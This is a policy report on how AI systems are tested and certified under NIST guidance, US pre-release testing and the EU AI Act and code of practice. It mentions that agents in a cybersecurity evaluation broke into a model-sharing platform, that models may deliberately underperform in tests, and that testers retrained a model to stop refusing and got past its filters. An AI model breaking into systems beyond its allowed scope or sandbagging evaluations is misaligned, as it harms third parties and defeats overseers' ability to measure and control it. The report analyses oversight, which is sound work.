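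The institute published this draft in the last days of the Biden administration. Digital Policy Alert's *National Institute of Standards and Technology updated guidelines on managing misuse risk* records that the consultation closed in March 2025 and lists no final version. NIST has since returned to part of the subject in *Towards Best Practices for Evaluating SI-Driven Uplift* (2026), published on 24 November. It is seeking comments by 22 February on how to evaluate uplift, the extra help a model gives someone beyond what they already know. "SI" stands for superintelligence. In September 2026 President Trump ordered federal agencies to use that term instead of AI, according to Giella's *Trump's superintelligence rebrand causes confusion among federal agencies* (2026).

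### Zero drafts

International standards take years to write, partly because committees often start without a draft. In March 2025 NIST began a pilot in which it writes a full "zero draft" with comments from anyone interested, then submits it to a standards organisation, which will probably change it. A zero draft is therefore a proposal, and conforming to one does not amount to conforming to a standard.

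The zero draft on testing, evaluation, verification and validation (TEVV) is the more relevant and less advanced of the first two. NIST's *Outline* proposes a general structure and a map of the main concepts. It leaves specific testing methods to an appendix because they are diverse and sometimes immature. This is sensible, but it means the resulting standard may cover how to plan and describe tests without covering how to run them. NIST also asked how the approach would fit with existing ISO/IEC guidance on testing AI, which has similar gaps.

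The other zero draft, *Guidance and Templates for Public-Facing AI Documentation* (Amironesei and Dunietz, 2026), has moved faster. It provides templates for describing models and datasets to the public, and comments closed on 16 September. A template with a field for test conditions would help the CV firm notice that its supplier had left those conditions out.

NIST has published a separate draft, called TEVV-Athlon, on how an organisation can design its own evaluation. ANSI's *NIST Seeks Comments on New AI Evaluation Framework* (2026) describes a four-stage method that starts from the organisation's own testing objectives instead of using one test for everybody. NIST presents it as a response to the Risk Management Framework's call for a TEVV methodology. After NIST told organisations to measure in that framework, it took more than three years to offer them a general draft method for deciding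 what to measure.

### CAISI as a tester

NIST's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which began as the US AI Safety Institute, wrote much of this guidance and also tests models. It recently became the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence (CAISSI), according to FedScoop's *Scale publishes first AI benchmark through CAISSI partnership* (2026), but most of its publications carry the name CAISI.

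In April 2026 CAISI evaluated DeepSeek V4 Pro, a Chinese model that anyone can download. NIST reports that the centre ran it and several American models on nine benchmarks covering hacking, software engineering, natural sciences, abstract reasoning and mathematics. Two of the benchmarks used questions that the models could not have seen in training, including a software test that CAISI had built. CAISI concluded that DeepSeek V4 was the most capable Chinese model it had tested in these fields, and about eight months behind the leading American models. It also compared the model's cost with that of GPT-5.4 mini, a cheap OpenAI model, on seven benchmarks. DeepSeek V4 was more cost-efficient on five of the seven, and ranged from 53% cheaper to 41% more expensive.

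This is fairly pure system-based evidence, since CAISI did not need to know how DeepSeek manages its work. However, it measures the model's capabilities, not its safety. The eight-month figure also combines five fields, so the gap in any one could be quite different. CAISI has an official interest in the comparison too, because its tasks under the AI Action Plan include studying Chinese models and whether they repeat the Chinese Communist Party's positions. The held-out questions and published methods make the result easier to trust despite that interest.

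CAISI and the UK AI Security Institute jointly tested another Chinese model in July. NIST's *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) includes a benchmark in which a model is given a software flaw and must write a working attack. The chart shows 95% confidence intervals, as NIST advises. The testers disabled the safeguards around the closed American models, as in the UK institute's own hacking tests, so the results do not describe the public products.

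The centre has also developed DualChem with the company Scale AI. It is a set of 600 chemistry questions whose answers could serve good or bad purposes. Scale tested about 30 models, which were typically about 50% accurate, and the best reached about 67%. FedScoop reports that models usually answered even the questions they identified as potentially dangerous, and that whether they answered did not depend on how the risk compared with the benefit. With 600 questions, a score of 50% has a margin of error of about four percentage points. The test measures the quality of answers, which is only indirect evidence of uplift, because a novice might not be able to carry out a correct procedure. Like Gray Swan, Scale keeps its questions private.

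These results can affect sales as well as policy. CAISI has an agreement with the General Services Administration, which buys for the federal government, to support evaluations during procurement.

### Access before release

Anyone can test a downloadable model, but the government needs the developer's permission to test a closed one before release. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a voluntary framework for such testing. Lawfare's *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI Model Licensing System* (2026) reports that the framework gives the government access up to 30 days before release. Stanciuc's *US finalises voluntary tests for AI models’ hacking powers* (2026) reports that the White House finished the framework by its August deadline. The tests assess how well a model can carry out cyberattacks, so a developer could take part and learn nothing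 about bias or other harms.

CAISI is an obvious body to do such testing, since it had already evaluated frontier models with leading American companies. It is hard for outsiders to tell how much of the work under the order it does. The Information's *Trump Administration Refuses to Release Information on AI Testing Framework* reports that the Office of the National Cyber Director declined to give a non-profit key documents about the framework, despite an agreement in September that followed a lawsuit. Outsiders therefore cannot check which tests the government runs or whether any result would lead it to object to a release.

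It is also debatable how voluntary the arrangement is. Ten days after the order, the Commerce Department used export controls to make Anthropic withdraw its two most advanced models until 1 July. The Lawfare analysis calls the result a licensing system in practice. If that is right, a developer does have to meet a pass mark, but the government has not published it.

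## EU standards for high-risk AI systems

The AI Act regulates high-risk AI systems much as EU law regulates lifts, toys and medical devices. Since 1985, EU product laws have set only "essential requirements" and left the technical detail to European standards, as the European Commission explained in a reply to the European Ombudsman. Before selling a product, the manufacturer must show that it meets the requirements and then put the CE mark on it. Under the Act, the CV firm has the role of manufacturer, and its tool is the product.

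### Requirements on the system and on its provider

The text of the Act, available in AGORA's *Regulation (EU) 2024/1689* (2024), places seven requirements on each high-risk system.

| Article | Subject | What the provider has to do |
|---|---|---|
| 9 | Risk management | Identify and reduce risks to health, safety and fundamental rights, and test the system against metrics and thresholds chosen beforehand |
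| 10 | Data | Use relevant and sufficiently representative data, and check them for bias |
| 11 | Technical documentation | Record how the system works and how the provider tested it |
| 12 | Logging | Build the system so that it records events automatically |
| 13 | Information for users | State the system's purpose, accuracy and known limits in its instructions |
| 14 | Human oversight | Design the system so that people can understand, override and stop it |
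| 15 | Accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity | Achieve an "appropriate" level of each and maintain it |

Article 15 deals most directly with a system's behaviour, but it contains no figures. Most of the other articles require a process, a document or a feature. All seven apply to a particular system, so a provider can't meet them with a good company-wide policy alone. Article 13 should also help buyers, since an employer could find the CV tool's measured accuracy in its instructions.

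Article 17 separately requires the provider to have a quality management system. The system must include written policies and procedures on 13 subjects, including design, testing, data, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents. *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), which amended the Act, lets small and medium-sized firms with no partner or linked companies handle some of these subjects in a simplified way.

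### Internal control and the notified body

Before selling a high-risk system, the provider must complete a conformity assessment. Annex III of the Act lists eight areas of high-risk use, and in seven of them, including employment, providers assess their own systems. In the eighth, biometrics, which includes systems that recognise faces or emotions, a notified body may have to do the assessment.

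The self-assessment is called internal control. It consists of three checks, which appear in DATUREX's *Annex VI*, a reprint of that part of the Act:

1. The provider verifies that its quality management system complies with Article 17.
2. It examines the technical documentation to assess whether the system meets the requirements in the table above.
3. It verifies that the way it designed and developed the system, and its monitoring after sale, match the documentation.

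The provider carries out all three checks itself, which ISO/IEC calls a first-party assessment. None of the checks involves testing the system. The provider instead reviews its own reports of the tests it should already have done under Article 9.

Annex VII describes the other route:

1. The provider applies to a notified body, and sends it the documents on its quality management system and the technical documentation for the systems it covers.
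2. The notified body decides whether the quality management system satisfies Article 17 and gives its reasons.
3. It examines the technical documentation of the system. Where relevant, and as far as its task requires, it gets full access to the training, validation and testing data.
4. It can ask the provider for more evidence or more tests. If the provider's tests do not satisfy it, it must carry out adequate tests itself.
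5. If it still cannot tell whether the system complies, it can make a reasoned request for access to the trained model, including its parameters. It must first have exhausted all other reasonable means.
6. If the system complies, the notified body issues a certificate, which for an Annex III system lasts at most four years. It then audits the quality management system periodically and may test the system again during those audits.

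If the training data do not meet the requirements, the provider has to retrain the system before applying again.

The second route therefore starts with process evidence and documents, and adds direct examination of the system only if these leave doubts. A notified body that finds the provider's test reports convincing can approve a system without running it. The assessment of PIP's breast implants had the same weakness: the certifier examined no implants because nothing had made it suspicious. The AI Act, however, clearly specifies what a dissatisfied notified body must do and gives it access to the data from the start.

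A provider of a biometric system can choose internal control if it has fully applied harmonised standards that cover the requirements on the system, or common specifications. Otherwise it must use a notified body. Common specifications are technical rules the Commission can write when suitable standards are missing.

AI in products that already have their own EU safety laws, such as medical devices, follows the assessment procedure in those laws. The EU's amendment makes clear that the Annex VII rules on access to data, tests and models apply there too. Notified bodies that already assess such products can assess the AI in them for now if they meet conditions on matters such as competence, but they must apply for designation under the AI Act by 28 January 2028. Where a product law lets manufacturers assess their own products because they have applied harmonised standards, they can still do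 so only if they have also applied standards or common specifications covering all the AI Act's requirements on the system.

### Why the Commission did not simply adopt ISO/IEC 42001

European standards bodies can adopt an international standard in full, and the European Commission says they prefer to rely on international standards where these fit the law. The Commission decided that ISO/IEC 42001 did not fit. *Harmonised Standards for the European AI Act*, a 2024 brief from the Joint Research Centre, the Commission's science service, gives the fullest explanation, though it does not necessarily reflect the Commission's position.

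They first argue that existing international standards tend to protect the objectives of organisations that use AI, whereas the Act protects the health, safety and fundamental rights of individuals. These two aims can lead to very different ratings of the same risk. For example, a suitable applicant whom the CV tool rejects loses the chance of a job. The risk to the firm is small, because the applicant will probably never find out why they were rejected, so the firm is unlikely to face a complaint or lose a customer.

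This argument is somewhat unfair to ISO/IEC 42001, under which risk assessments also cover consequences for individuals. The standard leaves the final decision on acceptable risk to the organisation, whereas under the Act an authority can disagree with the provider's initial judgement and treat the system as unlawful.

Second, the Joint Research Centre wants standards for the Act to complement the "organisation-centric view" of the international documents with a "system and product-centric view". It says the standards should follow a product from the first idea to monitoring in use, and providers should show through testing that their risk controls work. It cites the standards for other EU product-safety laws as a better model, although those do not deal with fundamental rights.

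A standard must also be specific enough to comply with. Documents that contain only guidance cannot support a presumption of conformity (the legal assumption that whoever follows a harmonised standard meets the requirements it covers). The Joint Research Centre warns that a large number of abstract requirements would be "highly counterproductive". It still sees some use for ISO/IEC 42001 and suggests that the European standard could refer to its relevant clauses.

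### Why there is no general pass mark

The Joint Research Centre says that the standards, though product-centred, may be unable to prescribe accuracy metrics and thresholds for every high-risk system. The standards are mostly horizontal, meaning that they apply across sectors, and an error rate that is good in one sector can be terrible in another. A CV tool that missed 5% of suitable applicants would be a great improvement on the firm's 27%, but a lift door that failed to detect 5% of the people standing in it would soon injure someone.

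China's 90% threshold for generative services does not really contradict this, because it applies to one broad kind of service and a fixed list of risks. The Joint Research Centre also mentions European work on accuracy standards for language processing and computer vision, which could provide more detailed requirements for some uses.

For everything else, it proposes that standards should regulate how a provider chooses its metric and threshold, and require those choices to be "demonstrably appropriate and effective". This is more demanding than ISO/IEC 42001, under which the CV firm could keep its 30% target. How much more demanding depends on wording the standards committee has yet to finalise. For example, the firm could probably keep its target if the standard required only a written justification, but the target might be hard to defend if the firm had to compare its tool with the recruiters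 it replaces.

### EN 18286

The first harmonised standard for the high-risk rules is EN 18286:2026, on quality management. CEN-CENELEC's *EN 18286 in the Spotlight* (2026) describes it as a set of requirements and guidance for organisations in any sector that provide AI systems. The European standards bodies CEN and CENELEC adopted it on 12 July 2026, according to Digital Policy Alert. It gained legal effect in October, when the Commission published a reference to it in the EU's Official Journal. Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026) reports that the Commission announced this on 19 October.

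EN 18286 covers the duties in Article 17, many of which older standards leave out. In slides for a webinar, BSI (2026), the British standards body, compared some of those duties with the two best-known management standards:

| Article 17 requires | ISO 9001 (quality) | ISO/IEC 42001 (AI management) |
|---|---|---|
| A strategy for complying with the Act | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Design and testing of each AI system | General rules for making products | Requirements for processes, with selectable controls |
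| Data management | No equivalent | Selectable controls |
| Monitoring after sale | No equivalent | Evaluation of the organisation's performance |
| Reporting of serious incidents | No equivalent | No equivalent |
| Communication with authorities | No equivalent | No equivalent |

BSI also sells certification, so it benefits if companies conclude that they need another standard. But anyone can check BSI's comparison against Article 17, and BSI presents EN 18286 as an addition to ISO/IEC 42001 rather than a replacement.

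A provider cannot opt out of reporting serious incidents under the Act, whereas it could leave out one of ISO/IEC 42001's selectable reference controls. The row on monitoring shows the Act's product-centred view. The Act requires the provider to monitor how the CV tool treats applicants after sale, since the tool can get worse even while the organisation performs well by its own measures.

EN 18286 is a process standard. A firm that follows it is presumed to have a quality management system that meets Article 17, but none of its products is presumed to be accurate.

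### The standards still to come

The Commission asked CEN and CENELEC for standards in ten areas in May 2023, with a deadline of April 2025. They missed it, and then missed an extended deadline of August 2025, according to the European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a research note with updates to October 2026. By that month EN 18286 was the only one in place and the rest were still in development. They include the five that bear most directly on how a system behaves:

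| Subject | What the Joint Research Centre expects the standard to explain |
|---|---|
| Risk management | How to find risks to people and show by testing that measures against them work |
| Data | How to measure whether data are representative, correct and complete |
| Accuracy | How to choose, justify and measure a metric and threshold |
| Robustness | The conditions under which to test how a system copes with errors and faults |
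| Cybersecurity | Security objectives for the whole system, including protection from attacks such as poisoned training data |

Standards on logging, transparency, human oversight and conformity assessment are also unfinished. The human oversight standard could matter a great deal for the CV tool, because the CV firm has simply assumed that recruiters will correct the tool's mistakes. The Joint Research Centre wants the standard to set criteria for testing whether oversight works, with real people where necessary.

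A process standard probably came first because quality management has decades of standards to build on, including those for other regulated products. Risk management aimed at fundamental rights, by contrast, was new to AI standardisation, and the committee had to agree on what to measure as well as how. Wassyng and colleagues gave a similar explanation for why software engineers came to rely on process.

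The order still has practical effects. Article 17 requires a provider to record which technical standards it applies and, where they don't cover a requirement, how it will meet that requirement. For now, a provider that follows EN 18286 has to supply its own methods for this part. An assessor can confirm that the provider has a procedure for testing accuracy, but has no harmonised standard for judging the test.

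If the other standards are not ready when the rules start to apply, and the Commission has not written common specifications, every provider of a biometric system will need a notified body. Manufacturers of some other products will lose the option of self-assessment. The delay would therefore bring more outside scrutiny to those systems, but not to CV-screening tools, whose providers use internal control whether or not there are standards.

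### The new dates

The European Union gave the missing standards as one reason for postponing the rules on high-risk systems. It also cited delays in setting up national authorities.

| Systems | Old date | New date |
|---|---|---|
| Uses listed in Annex III, such as recruitment and biometrics | 2 August 2026 | 2 December 2027 |
| AI in products with their own EU safety laws, listed in Annex I | 2 August 2027 | 2 August 2028 |

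The new dates are fixed, so the rules will apply then even if the standards are late again. For machinery, the EU instead moved most of the requirements out of the AI Act, and the Commission has to write equivalent ones into the machinery rules by 2 August 2028.

### The Ombudsman's inquiry

JTC 21, the committee responsible for these standards, brings together experts from industry, academia and civil society, and works largely out of public view. The European Trade Union Confederation's *AI standardisation Inclusiveness Newsletter* (2025) notes that all of JTC 21's unfinished projects are confidential. Readers may also have to pay for the final text. iTeh's *Artificial intelligence* (2026), for example, lists EN 18286 for sale as a download.

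In July 2025 Corporate Europe Observatory, which campaigns against corporate lobbying, complained to the European Ombudsman. It argued that a few large companies dominated the standards work and that the European Commission was failing to make it transparent. It wanted the Commission to publish the experts' affiliations and the committee's minutes and working documents, and to make consultants name their clients. It had already asked for some of this information, but the Commission replied that the department in charge did not receive the minutes directly and held no documents showing who the experts worked for.

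The Commission told the Ombudsman that standardisation is a private activity, which it monitors without drafting the standards. Seven of its officials were registered as observers on the committee, and CEN and CENELEC had to report every six months on matters including the participation of small firms and civil society. In February 2025 about a dozen officials reviewed all the drafts. The Commission also reviews each finished standard before giving it legal effect.

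The European Ombudsman's case summary, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), records a decision of 25 November 2026. The Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, found no maladministration and accepted that the Commission's review of finished standards was meaningful, but she made several suggestions for encouraging the standards bodies to be more open. Her office announced these suggestions two days later in *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026).

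Adam Leon Smith's *prEN 18286, Artificial Intelligence* counts 17 outside organisations with partner or liaison status on the committee, including trade unions and a network of equality bodies, and they could comment on the draft of EN 18286. But if the committee chose a lenient rule on accuracy, a rejected applicant would currently have little chance of finding out why, or who had argued for it. This matters more for the coming standards than for EN 18286, because the coming standards will influence how many errors providers can defend.

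### The CV tool under internal control

The CV firm first has to find out whether the rules apply to its tool. Under the European Union's amendment, a high-risk system on the market before 2 December 2027 is exempt until its design changes significantly. If its intended users are public authorities, the exemption ends by 2 August 2030 at the latest. The firm makes about 200 prompt changes a year, and it is not obvious which of them count as significant design changes. Suppose it avoids this problem by launching a new version in early 2028, which has to comply from the start.

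The firm sets up a quality management system that follows EN 18286. It also needs a written agreement with the company that supplies its language model. The amended Act requires this agreement to specify the information, technical access and other help the firm needs to comply. A sensible agreement would require the supplier to notify the firm of every update to the model.

Next, the firm assesses the risks to applicants and sets its metrics and thresholds before it runs the tests. To find out whether the tool marks down disabled people, the firm may need data on applicants' disabilities, which EU law protects strictly. The amended Act allows the firm to use this data if synthetic or anonymised data would not be good enough, and if the firm restricts access and deletes the data afterwards. The firm puts the test reports into the technical documentation and states in the instructions that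 it tested the tool only on applications for office jobs.

The three checks might then go as follows:

| Check | What the firm finds |
|---|---|
| Quality management system | It has procedures for every subject in Article 17, and staff follow them |
| Technical documentation | The tool wrongly rejects 27% of suitable applicants, which the firm considers appropriate because recruiters can override it |
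| Design, development and monitoring | They match the documentation, apart from one late report |

The firm signs a declaration of conformity, adds the CE mark, registers the tool in an EU database and starts selling it. No one outside the firm has examined the 27%, though an ISO/IEC 42001 auditor could at least have asked about it.

The legal position is different, however, because the firm has declared that the tool meets legal requirements. A national authority can ask for the documentation and dispute whether 27% is an appropriate level of accuracy. The employer can also read the figure in the instructions and buy another tool. Both safeguards depend on someone checking the figure, and the tool may already have wrongly rejected thousands of people by the time an authority does.

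The firm must repeat the assessment if it later makes a change that it did not plan for in the first assessment and that affects compliance or the tool's purpose. A new line in the prompt that penalises career gaps could well be such a change, though the firm is again the first to decide whether it is.

A notified body with access to the test data might have discovered that the developers had already used the same 1,000 applicants to adjust the tool. It could have asked for a test on new applicants, or run one itself. But if it had requested the model's parameters, the CV firm could not have supplied them, because they belong to the company that trained the model.

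## The EU code of practice for general-purpose AI models

If the CV tool's language model is among the most advanced, the company that trained it can use the Code's Safety and Security chapter to show that it meets its systemic-risk duties under the AI Act. *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (Samwald, Bengio and colleagues) divides the chapter into ten commitments. A company that signs the chapter writes two main documents. The Framework sets out how the company assesses and reduces systemic risk across its models, and a Model Report explains why it considers a particular model's risks acceptable.

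### What each commitment assures

| Commitment | What the signatory does | Kind of evidence |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Framework | Writes, follows and updates it | Process |
| 2. Risk identification | Lists the model's systemic risks and how each could lead to harm | Process |
| 3. Risk analysis | Tests the model and estimates each risk | Behaviour |
| 4. Risk acceptance | Decides whether the risks are acceptable | A judgement that draws on both |
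| 5. Safety mitigations | Adds safeguards, such as filters, and tests them | Behaviour |
| 6. Security mitigations | Protects the model from theft | Process |
| 7. Model Report | Reports the results and its reasons for proceeding | A judgement that draws on both |
| 8. Responsibilities | Decides who manages risk, gives them resources and promotes a healthy risk culture | Process |
| 9. Serious incidents | Tracks and reports them | Process, with some evidence of behaviour in use |
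| 10. Documentation | Keeps records and publishes summaries | Process |

Six of the ten commitments mainly produce process evidence, but this count understates the role of testing, which has its own detailed appendix. Samwald and colleagues sort the commitments slightly differently, classing the Model Report as a governance measure along with the Framework, responsibilities, incident reports and documentation. The Model Report fits better with the decision on acceptance, because it contains test results as well as the company's reasons for going ahead.

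### Foreseeable systems and compulsory risks

Although the chapter covers only models, its recital (b) also mentions foreseeable systems, and several measures add detail on these. Signatories test a model with the kinds of software and tools they expect it to have. In the Model Report, they explain their assumptions about how others would use the model. If they sell products that contain the model, they also monitor it there.

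This does not extend the chapter to every harm a system can cause. Signatories always have to assess four risks:

- chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear attacks or accidents
- loss of control, in which people can no longer reliably direct or shut down a model
- cyber offence
- harmful manipulation of large populations or important decision-makers

Providers identify any other systemic risks themselves. They have to consider discrimination, among other examples, but a risk counts as systemic only if it is specific to the capabilities of the most advanced models. A much weaker model can also mark down women's CVs, so the CV tool's supplier would have good grounds for leaving unfair shortlisting out of its assessment.

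*AI, Digital Platforms, and the New Systemic Risk* (2025) describes considerable tension during the negotiations over which risks to prioritize. One side wanted to concentrate on extreme risks to society. The other wanted equal concern for risks to fundamental rights, which might affect many vulnerable people sooner, though covering them would make providers' costs harder to predict. The compulsory list of risks is closer to the first view, since only the entry on manipulation mentions fundamental rights.

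### Cyber offence, from scenario to release

Suppose the CV firm's supplier wants to release a new model it has trained. It has to assess the model for cyber offence, which Samwald and colleagues define as the risk of enabling large-scale, sophisticated cyberattacks. Most steps in the assessment use measurements of the model's behaviour, but the supplier makes its own choice at every step.

| Step | Where measured behaviour enters | What the supplier chooses |
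|---|---|---|
| Scenarios | Hardly at all | Which attackers and attacks to consider |
| Evaluation | The model's score on hacking tasks | Which tasks to use |
| Elicitation | The score after a serious effort to raise it | When to stop trying |
| Risk estimate | The score is one input | How a score translates into harm |
| Tiers | The score helps decide the tier | Where each tier begins |
| Safety margin | Past errors in similar tests | How wide to make it |
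| Decision | Tests of the safeguards | How much remaining risk to accept |
| Monitoring | Incidents and further tests | What should trigger a new assessment |

In this hypothetical example, the supplier begins with scenarios. The Code leaves it to decide how many are appropriate and how detailed they should be. The supplier writes two. In the first, a gang with little technical skill uses the model to attack hospitals. In the second, experienced hackers use it to find unknown flaws in the software that runs power grids. The supplier also gathers information that does not depend on the model, such as records of past attacks and interviews with experts. If it had not thought of the second scenario, it might never have tested for that danger.

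For the evaluation, the supplier gives the model 200 hacking tasks in simulated networks. Its methods must be at least state of the art and include some open-ended testing to look for unexpected behaviour. The results need three qualities:

- Internal validity means that a result is as accurate as possible within the test. A signatory can support this with a large enough sample, checks that the model did not train on the questions, and a close reading of transcripts.
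- External validity means that the result is a usable guide to behaviour outside the test. A signatory can support this by documenting how the test differs from the real setting.
- Reproducibility means that other people can get consistent results with the same data, code and conditions.

The testers also need enough time. Samwald and colleagues give at least 20 business days as an example of what is appropriate for most risks and methods. Because the 20 days are not a minimum, a signatory that allowed ten could still argue that ten were enough.

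With a simple prompt, the model solves 14% of the tasks. The testers then give it hacking software and more computing time, and retrain it so that it stops refusing. It now solves 38%. The second figure is the relevant one under the Code, which requires elicitation (the effort to bring out everything a model can do) to be at least state of the art. The testers must try to prevent the model from deliberately underperforming. They must also at least match the abilities of the attackers in the scenarios, and the tools and software the model will probably have when it is in use.

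The choice of scenarios affects how hard the testers have to try, because a gang with little skill is easier to match than experienced hackers. For theft of the model itself, Samwald and colleagues describe one kind of attacker quite precisely, as roughly equivalent to ten experienced professionals with several months and up to €1 million to spend. They don't describe the people who might misuse the model as precisely, so the supplier has to write its own description.

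To assess risk from a score of 38%, the supplier has to estimate how likely the harm is and how severe it would be. Suppose 400 gangs try to attack hospitals each year and eight of them (2%) cause serious damage. If the model raises their success rate to 3%, there will be four more serious attacks a year, which at €20 million each adds €80 million of harm. If it raises the rate to 6%, there will be 16 more, adding €320 million. The hacking test does not show which rate is closer to the truth, so the supplier has to rely on experts' opinions. The Code also allows qualitative estimates, so the supplier may call the risk "moderate" without calculating it.

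The supplier next compares the model with its risk tiers. Each tier must describe what a model can do in measurable terms, and there must be at least one tier that the model has not reached. A supplier whose model reaches the top tier therefore has to add a higher one. The supplier has set the start of Tier 2 at 30% of the hacking tasks and Tier 3 at 60%. These limits are easy to check but rather arbitrary, since nobody has shown that a model becomes much more dangerous at 60%.

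OpenAI, which has signed the Code, defines its risk thresholds with descriptions instead of percentages. Under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, a model is in Tier 2 for cyber offence if it substantially helps small organisations carry out more attacks, for example by automating entire attacks on "reasonably hardened" targets. One way to reach Tier 3 is to find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-protected critical systems without human help. OpenAI calls these thresholds measurable, but two testers could easily disagree about what counts as "reasonably hardened". The company makes a "holistic judgment" based on all the evidence. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* points out that companies' safety frameworks typically lack explicit quantitative risk thresholds, unlike risk management in aviation or nuclear power.

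The supplier must also allow a safety margin for test errors, later improvements in the model's abilities and safeguards that fail. The Code does not specify the size of this margin. The supplier chooses ten percentage points, so it treats Tier 3 as beginning at 50%. With 200 tasks, a score of 38% has a 95% confidence interval of about 31% to 45%, so the model stays in Tier 2. But if outsiders later publish better software for running the model, and the model then solves 52% of the tasks, the supplier will have to treat it as Tier 3. To deal with this problem, OpenAI treats the result of a single round of elicitation as a lower bound on what a model can do. It has also treated some models as having crossed a threshold because it could not rule out that they had.

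Because the model is in Tier 2, the supplier applies the safeguards its Framework prescribes for that tier. It filters out hacking requests and gives full access only to vetted security firms. It then tests the safeguards under attack, and the testers get past the filters once in every 500 attempts. The Code requires thorough tests if the decision to release depends on the safeguards, but it does not specify whether one in 500 is good enough.

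If the supplier finds the remaining risk unacceptable, it must hold back, restrict or withdraw the model, and it must add safeguards and repeat the assessment before proceeding. As under ISO/IEC 42001, this constrains the supplier even though the supplier wrote the criterion for acceptable risk. Under the Code, a regulator also receives the criterion, the result and the reasons for releasing the model.

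Monitoring starts once the model is on sale. The supplier collects users' reports, looks for signs of misuse and runs lighter tests at points it has set in its Framework. If the model contributes to a serious cybersecurity breach, the supplier must report it within five days of learning of the model's involvement. The deadline is two days for a serious and irreversible disruption of critical infrastructure.

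In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* (Herbosch, 2026) argues that this incident was reportable under the AI Act but that future ones may not be. If that is right, the monitoring step could miss some of the most informative evidence about how models behave.

In *How the EU AI Office Can See the Choices Behind Frontier Labs’*, Maria Federica Martino Lena (2026) objects that providers take positions on what "safe" means, which evaluations are conclusive and when to stop testing, yet nobody holds them accountable for these positions or makes them disclose them as decisions. The proposed remedy is a public taxonomy that would make such choices visible without dictating them. The complaint is slightly too strong for signatories, who have to justify their acceptance criteria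 in the Framework and keep track of their key decisions in case the AI Office, the part of the European Commission that supervises general-purpose models, asks for them. But the public cannot demand those records, so a public taxonomy would still add something.

### What the AI Office receives

The Model Report must justify in detail why the risks are acceptable and state the foreseeable conditions under which that justification would no longer hold. It is similar in form to an assurance case, a written argument that links a claim to its evidence. It must include all test results relevant to understanding the risks and explain how the testers elicited the model's capabilities and scored them. It also compares the risks with and without the safeguards.

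For each relevant evaluation, the signatory includes at least five random samples of the model's inputs and outputs, which let the AI Office see what the model did. If a software fault stopped the model early in one task out of ten, making it look less capable than it is, five random samples would miss the fault about 59% of the time. The AI Office would need 29 samples for a 95% chance of seeing it. It can ask for more samples, but it may have no reason to if the first five look normal.

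The AI Office should have the Model Report by the time the model goes on the market, but the Code does not give it a set period to review the report before release. A signatory may send the full report up to 15 business days late if it provides an interim version and the AI Office considers it to be acting in good faith. The interim version must include the reasons for proceeding but need not include the test results, so people could be using the model for three weeks before the AI Office sees those results.

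A signatory updates the report at least every six months for its most capable models, with some exceptions. It must also do this if it has reason to believe that something has seriously undermined the report's justification. Outsiders see much less, because signatories publish summaries of their Frameworks and Model Reports only as far as necessary to assess or reduce systemic risk, and they may remove sensitive commercial information. The CV firm might therefore learn very little from its supplier's Model Report.

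### The "similarly safe or safer" exemption

A signatory can skip some of this work for a model that is no riskier than one it has already assessed. It does not have to use outside evaluators, make routine six-monthly updates or publish a summary of the Model Report. It still has to identify the risks, write the Model Report and justify its use of the exemption in that report.

The exemption depends on a comparison with a "safe reference model". To qualify, a model must have been through the full assessment, the signatory must have found its risks acceptable, and the AI Office must have received its Model Report. A model on the market before the Code's publication in July 2025 can qualify without meeting these conditions. In either case, the signatory must know enough about the reference model and have no other reason to think its risks unacceptable. The Code assumes the signatory knows enough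 if it developed the model itself. The allowance for older models is unlikely to help a new frontier model, which will almost certainly score higher than one from early 2025, though a small, cheap model might not.

The new model then has to meet three conditions. Suppose the supplier releases an update that has the same benchmark scores as before but can run programs on a rented server and direct other AI models.

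| Condition | Result for cyber offence |
|---|---|
| No foreseeable risk scenario is materially different | Fails: the gang could tell the model to attack 500 hospitals, where previously its members had to carry out many of the steps |
| Scores on relevant light-weight benchmarks are all equal or lower, within a negligible margin of error | Passes on paper |
| There are no known differences that would foreseeably increase the risk materially, and no other reason to think it has increased | Fails: the tools let the model act on far more targets |

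Samwald and colleagues list access to tools and to other AI models as possible sources of systemic risk. They also give new tools as an example of a change that can require a signatory to update its Model Report. Adding a calendar or a calculator would probably not matter, but adding a server where the model can run its own programs clearly could.

The supplier's best reply is that attackers could already connect the old model to such tools, and that its testers had tried this. That might be a convincing reply about the experienced hackers in the second scenario. It is much weaker about the gang, because connecting the tools takes some skill and the update removes the need for that skill.

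The equal scores are also less reassuring than they seem. The benchmarks must follow the same rules as the other evaluations, so the testers should give the model the tools it will have in use. If they did and the scores stayed the same, the benchmarks may not include tasks in which the tools help.

The exemption applies to one risk at a time, so the update might still qualify for harmful manipulation, for example. For the routine updates, however, it has to qualify for every risk the company has identified. The exemption's main weakness is that two of its three conditions depend on what the company knows or can reasonably foresee. A company that looks less carefully for differences may find fewer of them. The Code limits this by requiring the company to identify risks first and to use a sufficiently wide safety margin in the comparison, but the company also chooses the margin.

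### How the drafters dropped performance indicators

Earlier drafts were more prescriptive. The second draft included key performance indicators (KPIs), which are figures or checks for judging whether a company has done what it promised. The experts who led the drafting received 427 submissions in the first consultation, 354 on the first draft and 336 on the second.

*Key opportunities for improvement in the EU AI Act’s second draft*, a paper in the German parliament's lobby register, gives the industry's objections. One was to a commitment to spend a specific percentage of engineering hours on certain safety work. The paper argues that this would lock in current methods instead of encouraging better ones. The argument is reasonable, since a company could meet such a target by having its engineers repeat a poor test. The other main objections had mixed success:

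| Subject | What the paper asks for | What the final chapter requires |
|---|---|---|
| Reports on adherence every six months | Remove them, and report updates when a model's risks change greatly | An assessment of the Framework and adherence to it at least every 12 months, and sooner if there is reason for doubt |
| "Non-restrictive" access for outside evaluators | Recognise other methods, such as bug bounties | "Adequate" access, time and resources, with exceptions |
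| Tests that take account of AI systems | Cover only what providers can do at the level of the model | Signatories consider foreseeable systems |

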